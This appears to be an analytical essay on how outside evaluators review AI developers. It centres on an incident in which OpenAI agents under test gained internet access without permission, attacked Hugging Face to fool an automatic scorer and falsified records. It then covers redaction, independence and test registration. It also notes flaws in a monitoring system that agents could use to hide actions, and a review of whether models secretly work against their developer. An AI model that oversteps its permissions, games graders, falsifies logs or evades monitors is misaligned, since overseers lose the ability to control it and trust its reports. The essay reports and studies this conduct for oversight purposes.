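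The volume of material was perhaps the most difficult problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The model also tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing, which could have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

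In effect, the investigators relied on the developer's model to read the developer's records. They could reduce this dependence by checking samples themselves, but they had only six days. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, which raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. Even so, they had no time to absorb much of the analysis from three of their twelve automated searches of the full set of transcripts.

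The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody could easily test how the model would have behaved in a different situation, for instance if every task had been solvable.

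### OpenAI's report on the same incident

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's report examines a few days in detail, with extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages and a long account of its methods and limits. OpenAI's report covers several months, including the company's response, the changes it has made and what it found in its training records.

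According to OpenAI's report, an internal team had noticed by 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the software repository as a message board and a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

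The June alert fell within the dates that OpenAI gave the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, but their questions concerned the agents' conduct rather than the company's. OpenAI deserves credit for volunteering facts that embarrass it, but the investigators had no mandate to find out what the on-call staff knew or whether there had been other warnings. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate its key findings. However, it retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, so some of that work may be privileged.

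The investigators also could not check OpenAI's account of training. The company found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. These findings reflect badly on OpenAI, so it had little reason to invent them. Its more favourable claims need more checking. For instance, it says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but the outside investigation did not cover safeguards.

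The two reports also give different impressions of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had already obtained by cheating. METR could conclude this because it had the agents' written reasoning. Without it, the investigators would probably have assumed that the agents wanted the answers, since the site had material about the test. OpenAI mentions attempts to deceive the scorer, but someone who read only its report could easily miss how important they were.

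The accounts of the falsified records also appear to conflict. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found falsified results in transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be right if those transcripts differ from the logs, or if OpenAI was describing other tests. The investigators could have asked about this if they had read OpenAI's report before publication.

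Forlini found that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents, any code, and the real agent messages that staff had shown at Black Hat, a security conference. Hugging Face's report on the attack was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did not respond to Forlini's request for comment about the prompt. METR supplies some of the missing information by quoting many messages and explaining that each agent had instructions to use only the intended method. The exact prompt would still help readers judge how clearly OpenAI had forbidden what the agents did.

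Readers could also misjudge how much time the outside investigation covered. Forlini and the Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), both give the period as 7 to 13 July. The official start date was 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software repository and erased the earlier message board. For the first ten days of the official period, they had to rely largely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

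### The Frontier Risk Report

Earlier in 2026, METR had carried out a broader review that did not start from an incident. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do and how fast AI was progressing. METR also learned how each company used and monitored AI internally.

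METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. Less than two months after publication, agents at OpenAI coordinated for days before the company understood what they were doing. The incident supports METR's general warning, although those agents were taking a test rather than doing ordinary work for the company's staff. An evaluator who had seen only the released models could not have judged how well developers monitored their internal ones.

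It is hard to know whether each company shared its best model. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary that may contain errors, says that all four companies confirmed that the models they shared were their best at the time. It adds that METR found none of these models significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. That comparison could reveal that a company had shared a model much weaker than its public one, but METR had to rely on the companies' word that they had not kept a stronger model secret.

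METR also sent each company a private report on its findings, and backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that participants could then approve the use of non-public evidence. The public therefore saw less than METR, which probably saw less than the four companies.

### Why the gaps arose

OpenAI chose some of the gaps in the Hugging Face investigation, but others would have existed even if it had wanted to share everything.

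| Gap | Main cause | What would have reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| No outside review of the response to the June alert | OpenAI and the investigators agreed on narrower questions | Questions about the company's conduct |
| No check on how training produced the behaviour | The agreement left this out | Access to the training records |
| Search results that the investigators had no time to absorb | Volume | More days and more people |
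| Erased activity and missing times | Poor records | Better logging before the test began |
| Results that agents had falsified | Poor records | Logs that agents can't alter |
| Early transcripts covering about 30 per cent of the attack | An unfinished investigation and a narrow search | A search for every agent that had used the board |

The gaps in the investigators' evidence had different causes and needed different remedies. A wider agreement would not have restored the erased activity, and better logs would not have let the investigators examine OpenAI's response. More time would have helped with the volume of material and perhaps with the early transcripts. OpenAI was still working out what had happened when the investigators arrived, so it had not yet put together some of the information they lacked on 31 July. Waiting for OpenAI to finish would have given them better data, but also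 given the company longer to settle on its own explanation before anyone else looked.

Some gaps have more than one cause. On 3 August OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader data, citing the time needed to assemble a very large set of records. Twelve days later it supplied a nearly complete set. This suggests the job was easier than it had seemed, although the set was narrower than the one the investigators had proposed, and OpenAI may have worked out how to collect it in the meantime.

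Developers may at first fail to record data by accident and later do so by choice. OpenAI may not have expected to need the time of every action in these tests. It now knows that investigators need those times, so if its records of the next incident lack them, the omission will be harder to explain as an accident. Reviewers can make it easier to judge whether an omission was deliberate by recording what they asked for, what the developer answered and when the data came. METR did this in an appendix. Without it, outsiders would have known that the data was incomplete but not how OpenAI had responded when the investigators asked for more.

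## Who chooses the reviewers and controls what they publish

METR could publish the record of its requests because OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could require them to remove any other nonpublic information before publication. METR and Redwood reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI had the final say on how much of the evidence readers saw. People often call such a review "independent" without saying in what respect.

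### Five kinds of independence

| Independence of | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Someone other than the developer picks the reviewer | The developer picks a reviewer it expects to be gentle |
| Payment | The reviewer's income doesn't depend on the developer | The reviewer avoids offending a client |
| Method | The reviewer decides what to examine and how | The developer picks a question that has a good answer |
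| Conclusion | The reviewer decides what the evidence shows | The two sides negotiate the verdict |
| Publication | The reviewer decides what to publish and when | The public sees only the favourable parts |

A reviewer can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, as is its standard policy, and chose its own methods, but OpenAI had to agree to the questions and could redact the answers. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was also unpaid. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell which sentences began as Anthropic's suggestions.

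Groups that rate developers from public information, such as AI Lab Watch, need nobody's permission to start work or publish, but they see only what developers have already released. The most independent reviewers tend to have the least access, and developers decide who gets more. A regulator could break this link by assigning reviewers at random, but for now Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own.

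Freedom to publish probably does the most to limit selective reporting, because a reviewer who has it can at least tell readers what the developer wouldn't let her examine. But it doesn't make up for losing all the other freedoms. If the developer picked the question, the reviewer could publish her full answer and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company's overall risk.

### How reports soften without a demand

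A developer can get a more favourable report without asking for one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return.

The Hugging Face report is a good example because its authors were open about the pressure. METR says that OpenAI gave feedback beyond its redactions, and that the investigators responded by making corrections and editing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the text notes it. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after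 serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

Nothing in these statements suggests that OpenAI made a threat, and the investigators' reasoning is easy to respect. Suppose a blunter report would have told the public slightly more about this attack, but with a one in ten chance that developers would refuse outside investigations of the next five attacks. An investigator who cared only about informing the public might well choose the milder wording. But she would face the same choice in every later report. Each report would then be slightly too mild, and readers couldn't correct for this because they wouldn't know how much she had toned down.

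Outsiders also can't easily judge edits to emphasis and tone. OpenAI's staff knew the incident well, and some of their feedback must have made the report more accurate. But an edit to structure can also make a finding easier to miss, for example by moving it from the first page to the fortieth. Evaluators could settle such doubts by keeping the first draft and a list of the changes the company asked for, then letting another reviewer bound to secrecy compare the versions.

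Some evaluators depend less than others on good relationships with AI developers. A commenter on a post about outside risk assessment on the forum LessWrong compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, in the commenter's telling, stayed quiet about Enron's fraud because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck, who wrote the post and works at Redwood, replied that Redwood mostly isn't in that position, since losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR, by contrast, has said that it depends on good relationships with developers. Redwood's involvement may have made the joint report firmer than METR's would have been alone. But both organisations said they had worried about deterring developers, which suggests that even an evaluator that doesn't need to be invited back may soften a report so that developers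 keep inviting others.

### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators used to have almost no formal rights. In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. As late as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defined outside assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. Under that definition, an evaluator could do the whole job by examining only what the developer had made claims about.

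Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised much more on 12 September 2026 in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He noted that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, identified this as the essay's most important concession. It fairly describes the problem of selective reporting, and Amodei is himself in a position to report selectively.

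His remedy was to put outside evaluators inside Anthropic. They would have desks, badges, company laptops, direct access to staff and permissions comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would mainly check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, as well as the finished products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called the access permanent.

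Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

At the end of the month, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but Reuters found that it doesn't specify how to conduct the evaluations. A company could claim to comply with either a permanent team of inspectors or a two-week review of one test, so the accord adds little to what Amodei and Altman had already promised.

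Evaluators tried to fill in the details themselves. In September they published an open letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Tom's Guide adds the condition that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The letter is far more specific than the accord, but no developer has to follow it.

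### The dispute over publication

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The sources said that the companies feared embedded staff would take secrets to rivals, and that both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

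Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

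Neither reply is an outright denial. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can have a lot of control over a report without approving its full text. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often ask suppliers for such terms, but the terms are more troubling in a contract with a reviewer, because almost everything a reviewer learns about an unreleased model is confidential.

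OpenAI's description of its standard practice also didn't match a review whose results came out later that month. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. This time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. It was reasonable to keep the methods of evading the monitor secret, but it is harder to see why readers couldn't be told whether anything had been removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified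 this.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic set out its terms for evaluators, which have three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may make redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee. METR was the only evaluator in the third tier.

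Reuters reports that METR's six staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This encouragement probably matters as much as the system access, since employees who know they may talk are more likely to mention tests that nobody wrote up.

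Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists four things that Anthropic says it wants from such an arrangement: expertise, independence (no financial or operational ties), deep access, and freedom to publish. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

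The first tier is less reassuring. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator that is new to handling secrets. But SecureBio must write its report knowing that Anthropic will use the experience to decide whether to give it more access. The rules therefore create the pressure that METR and Redwood described. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by basing promotion on how well an evaluator keeps secrets and publishing that standard in advance.

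### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Each assessor's access depends on the task.

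| Evaluator | Access | Main limits | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of internal risk teams | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Permanent |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Narrow questions | Needs Anthropic's approval | One report at a time |
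| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training records | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction and attestation | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Nothing outside that run | Report to follow | First phase of a pilot |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, safety evaluations and their results | Only evaluations done after the main training | No public results on internal-only models | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
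| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish findings as the work goes on | Pilot |

Apollo will send six people to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward this behaviour, that strong tests don't trigger it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must go through the company to follow up on confidential information,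 according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

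Transluce will study whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are good enough. It can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Goodfire, which specialises in working out what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing.

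OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power they need, but the passages thezvi quotes mention no fee, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also pays them. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. METR probably receives no payment from either company, given its policy.

thezvi argues that these are four sensible projects that do not add up to what Altman promised. The pilots are short, the evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of the company's daily conversation takes place, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Transluce's planned work in 2027, on how test results affect decisions to release a model, would come closest. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers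 whom OpenAI dismissed in October, said that evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised employee-like access in public.

OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds this plausible, and it would be hard to disprove because the accord requires so little. OpenAI also calls the agreements a first phase, so it may yet keep Altman's promise. But four months with selected staff is not employee-level access, and calling it that would be misleading.

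All of these arrangements are voluntary, including METR's at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps. Until a law requires access, companies can usually withdraw the access they have given.

### Redaction and attestation step by step

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of OpenAI's four sets of terms, and they treat documents and conversations differently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish a fact it learned by talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true.

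Suppose an evaluator with these terms is reviewing the hacking test with five settings, where the developer's limit was 40 per cent. An engineer tells her about the fifth setting, which scored 44. She first looks for the result in the records. If it is there, she has established the fact herself and doesn't need an attestation. The developer can still ask her to redact the score, but not simply because it is bad news. If the developer argues that the score is confidential, she may have to leave it out, but she can explain how the redaction affects her conclusion and readers' ability to assess it.

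If her agreed access doesn't cover the records, she asks the developer to attest that the fifth setting existed and scored 44. If it agrees, she can publish the score with the developer's attestation. If it declines, she can't publish what the engineer told her, but she can report the refusal and explain how it limits her conclusions, for example by writing that she could not establish whether the developer had reported every setting.

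This rule is reasonable because employees misremember things, and a chance remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. An attestation also lets a reviewer rely openly on something she can't fully check. In the Hugging Face investigation, for instance, OpenAI attested that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted, and METR could report both the attestation and that it had seen no sign of redaction.

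A developer's refusal to attest to an employee's statement is stronger evidence that the statement is false when the statement is favourable to the developer. Suppose that 80 out of 100 statements by employees are true, and that the developer never attests to a false one. If the statements are unfavourable, it might attest to half of the true ones. It would then refuse 60 statements, of which 40 are true, so a refusal lowers the chance that a statement is true from 80 per cent to 67. If the statements are favourable, the developer would want to attest to nearly all the true ones, perhaps 72 of the 80. It would then refuse 28, of which eight are true, so a refusal lowers the chance to 29 per cent.

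These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever a developer is more willing to confirm good news than bad. A refusal to confirm that no model attempted subversion during internal use would be a serious warning. A refusal to confirm an engineer's complaint would mean much less, because the developer would refuse whether the complaint was false or true but embarrassing. A reader who learns only that OpenAI declined an attestation can't tell which kind of refusal it was. Apollo should therefore name the claim that each refusal affects and, if it can, say whether the missing attestation would have supported that claim.

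An attestation request can also expose the employee who prompted it. If OpenAI chose the few employees who could talk to Apollo, it could probably guess which of them mentioned a fifth setting. Employees who remember the October dismissals may decide not to mention it. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would help as long as evaluators could also check what they heard without revealing who said it.

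The promise not to redact a finding "simply because" it is unfavourable is weaker than it sounds, because most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model are also confidential, which usually gives the developer another reason to redact them. Anthropic's system of categories agreed in advance is somewhat better, because the two sides argue about whether a passage belongs in a category instead of about the company's motives. Neither system has a neutral person to settle disputes. In trade-secret cases, a judge can read a document privately before deciding whether to keep it sealed, and evaluators and developers could appoint someone to do the same.

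### Trade secrets that are also evidence

Developers have real secrets to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars or more, and much of that value depends on methods that a competitor could copy. An evaluator who works inside several companies is unusually well placed to carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Clubic reports that Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR for this reason, although the company says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

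The objection is that the secrets are often also evidence of risk. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions, and the Hugging Face report contains two examples. OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack, citing intellectual property. It also redacted the number of times the agents' working environments had reset. The missing numbers hardly matter, because readers can still see that the resets came in waves, which is what METR wanted to show. The training context could matter a lot. A researcher had told the investigators that OpenAI trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers on a message board. Details of that training would be useful both to competitors and to people trying to prevent another attack.

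Evaluators may also need to know about a model's architecture. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make its written reasoning a poorer guide to its intentions. An evaluator who did not know about the design could trust the written reasoning too much.

Reuters describes two further protections under discussion, and both have drawbacks. Developers could have employees observe the evaluators at work, but staff may speak less freely when a colleague is watching. They could also bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would prevent some leaks, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company, and there aren't many qualified evaluators.

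Evaluators can partly protect companies' secrets themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which limit who inside METR knows what. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This seems better than exclusivity, because one organisation can review two rivals without sharing their secrets among its staff. But it also means fewer people can notice when both companies have the same problem.

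AI researchers take what they know with them when they move between companies, so evaluators are not the only people who could leak secrets. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a much better reason to keep a training method out of a public report than to withhold a relevant fact from an evaluator who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement.

### Reviewers with other business

The open letter's rule on commercial ties would probably exclude Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic chose the large consulting firm in September, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture also announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Each company expects to invest at least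 $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, "so independence and transparency are critical". He is right, and the arrangement makes that trust harder to earn. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators have no financial dependence on the company. Faculty's evaluators will know that their employer sells services together with the company they are criticising, even if Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, so it could still limit Faculty to work where a conflict of interest would do less harm, such as building tests that other evaluators run and interpret.

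thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is fairly good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, so readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because an evaluator that depends on a company for data and computing power can find it almost as hard to criticise the company as one that depends on it for income. METR doesn't take fees, so nobody there earns more by keeping OpenAI happy, but it could hardly have investigated the Hugging Face attack without the free computing power OpenAI provided.

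### Conclusions that rest on private facts

When a developer redacts the evidence but not the conclusion, the public has to decide how far to trust the reviewer. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", a term he uses for any report whose conclusion relies on facts the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean it as a criticism and expects to change the name. The term applies when an evaluator writes that she has seen private results and the risk looks low, but not when she writes that a developer ran five settings and gives the scores, even though readers can't check them.

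Readers can do much more with a report that includes the evaluator's results than with one that gives only her conclusion. If she publishes a score of 44 per cent and calls it acceptable, another expert can disagree. Nobody outside can find a mistake in her reasoning if she publishes only her opinion that the risk is low. Evaluators sometimes keep their own secrets too, such as their test questions.

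Sometimes an evaluator must either report a conclusion without its evidence or say nothing. A careful evaluator can mark what rests on private evidence, as METR tried to do in its review of Anthropic's risk report. Readers can then see which conclusions would still be supported if they ignored everything they had to take on trust.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat a developer that won't show them enough. Buck points out that giving a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad results. Assuming the worst removes that reward, as in the unravelling argument, but it may produce a rating that people inside the company know is wrong. AI Lab Watch once rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result.

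An evaluator could avoid the choice by reporting both her best estimate of the risk and a separate rating of how much the developer let her establish. For the hacking test, she might write that the model is probably below the limit but that the developer hasn't shown this, because she couldn't confirm how many settings the developer ran. The developer's staff could no longer dismiss her estimate as a punishment for secrecy, and a customer or regulator could act on the rating alone.

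## How an incomplete account can be detected

Comparing a report with the developer's records can show whether it is accurate, but not whether it is complete. In the hacking example, one report gave four settings with success rates between 12 and 31 per cent. A reviewer could recount the successes in every transcript from those settings, find no mistakes, and still know nothing about the fifth setting, where the success rate was 44 per cent.

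To find what is missing from a report, a reviewer has to start from something other than the report. Financial auditors have the same problem. An auditor who suspects that a company has invented sales picks entries in the accounts and asks for the invoices. If she suspects that it has left sales out, she picks delivery records at the warehouse and looks for the matching sales in the accounts. This works because the warehouse staff recorded the deliveries for their own purposes. A reviewer of AI systems needs a similar list of tests or runs that nobody can change after seeing the results, since otherwise whoever drops a bad result can drop its entry too.

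The agents' message board served this purpose in the Hugging Face investigation, where it let the investigators measure how many transcripts were missing.

### The drug regulator's list

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) found that antidepressants looked far more successful in journals than in the files of the US drug regulator, the FDA. This comparison was possible because the FDA had its own list of the 74 trials. A company seeking approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to use to support its application, state in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data, and then report the results using those methods. It also hands over the raw data, so the FDA's statisticians can check the analysis.

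Researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 drugs and looked for a journal article matching each trial. If they found none, they asked the company whether one existed, and sent their final request by certified letter with a deadline. They found no article for 23 trials, which involved 3,449 of the 12,564 patients in all the trials.

Turner and colleagues measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit by calculating an effect size, which is the difference between the average results for drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32 per cent. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, so the benefit was real but smaller than the journals suggested. They couldn't tell whether companies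 had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

A list of trials alone would not have exposed the whole problem. In the 11 trials that journal articles made look positive, the drug failed on the main measure the company had registered, but each article presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed result. Someone who knew only that the 11 trials existed would have found an article for each and assumed nothing was missing.

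Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The gap between the effect sizes had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and journals accurately reported almost half of the negative trials, up from about one in ten. New requirements to register trials took effect in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report the results. These rules probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs is a small sample.

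The list of newer trials contains another hint that registration works. It gives a public registry number for 22 of them, and all 22 reached a journal in some form, although the published versions of two failed trials made them look successful. Of the eight trials without a number, six were never published, and all six were negative. Five of those six tested the same drug, however, so they may reflect one company's habits.

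### Registering AI tests before they run

An AI developer could register its tests in much the same way. Before running a test, it would give the reviewer a short entry stating the model version, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring method and which score counts towards the limit. For the hacking test, the entry would list five settings and say that the highest score counts. The reviewer would notice if the developer switched to the average after seeing the results or reported only four settings. If the developer abandoned a setting, that setting would stay on the list with the reason.

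Hiding an AI test is much easier than hiding a drug trial, which takes many patients and usually months of work. One engineer can run an AI test in an afternoon, look at the score and register the test only if the model passes. The reviewer therefore needs a record of the tests the developer ran, in addition to the list of registered tests.

The auditor can also make unregistered tests less useful to the developer by giving no credit for good results from them while still taking bad results seriously. The developer decides which tests to register and can always register a test and run it again, so this is less unfair than it may seem.

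Developers should register the tests they will use to support a safety claim or a release decision, and automatic logs can record the rest. Registering every experiment would be a mistake, because engineers try things out all the time and would probably try fewer if each attempt required a form. If an informal experiment turns up something alarming, the developer should still report it and register a proper follow-up.

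Even the FDA's system has gaps, as the rofecoxib and aprotinin cases showed. A list of planned trials doesn't include an analysis that someone decides to run later.

### What 300 random transcripts can show

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts and 1 per cent of them show a problem, such as the model trying to disable its monitoring. A reviewer reads 300 at random. Each has a 99 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one problem.

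| Share of transcripts with the problem | Chance that 300 random draws include one | Draws needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling therefore works well for finding common problems but is likely to miss rare ones, which may be the most dangerous. The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every problem she reads. If she misses half of them, her chance of finding a 1-in-100 problem falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

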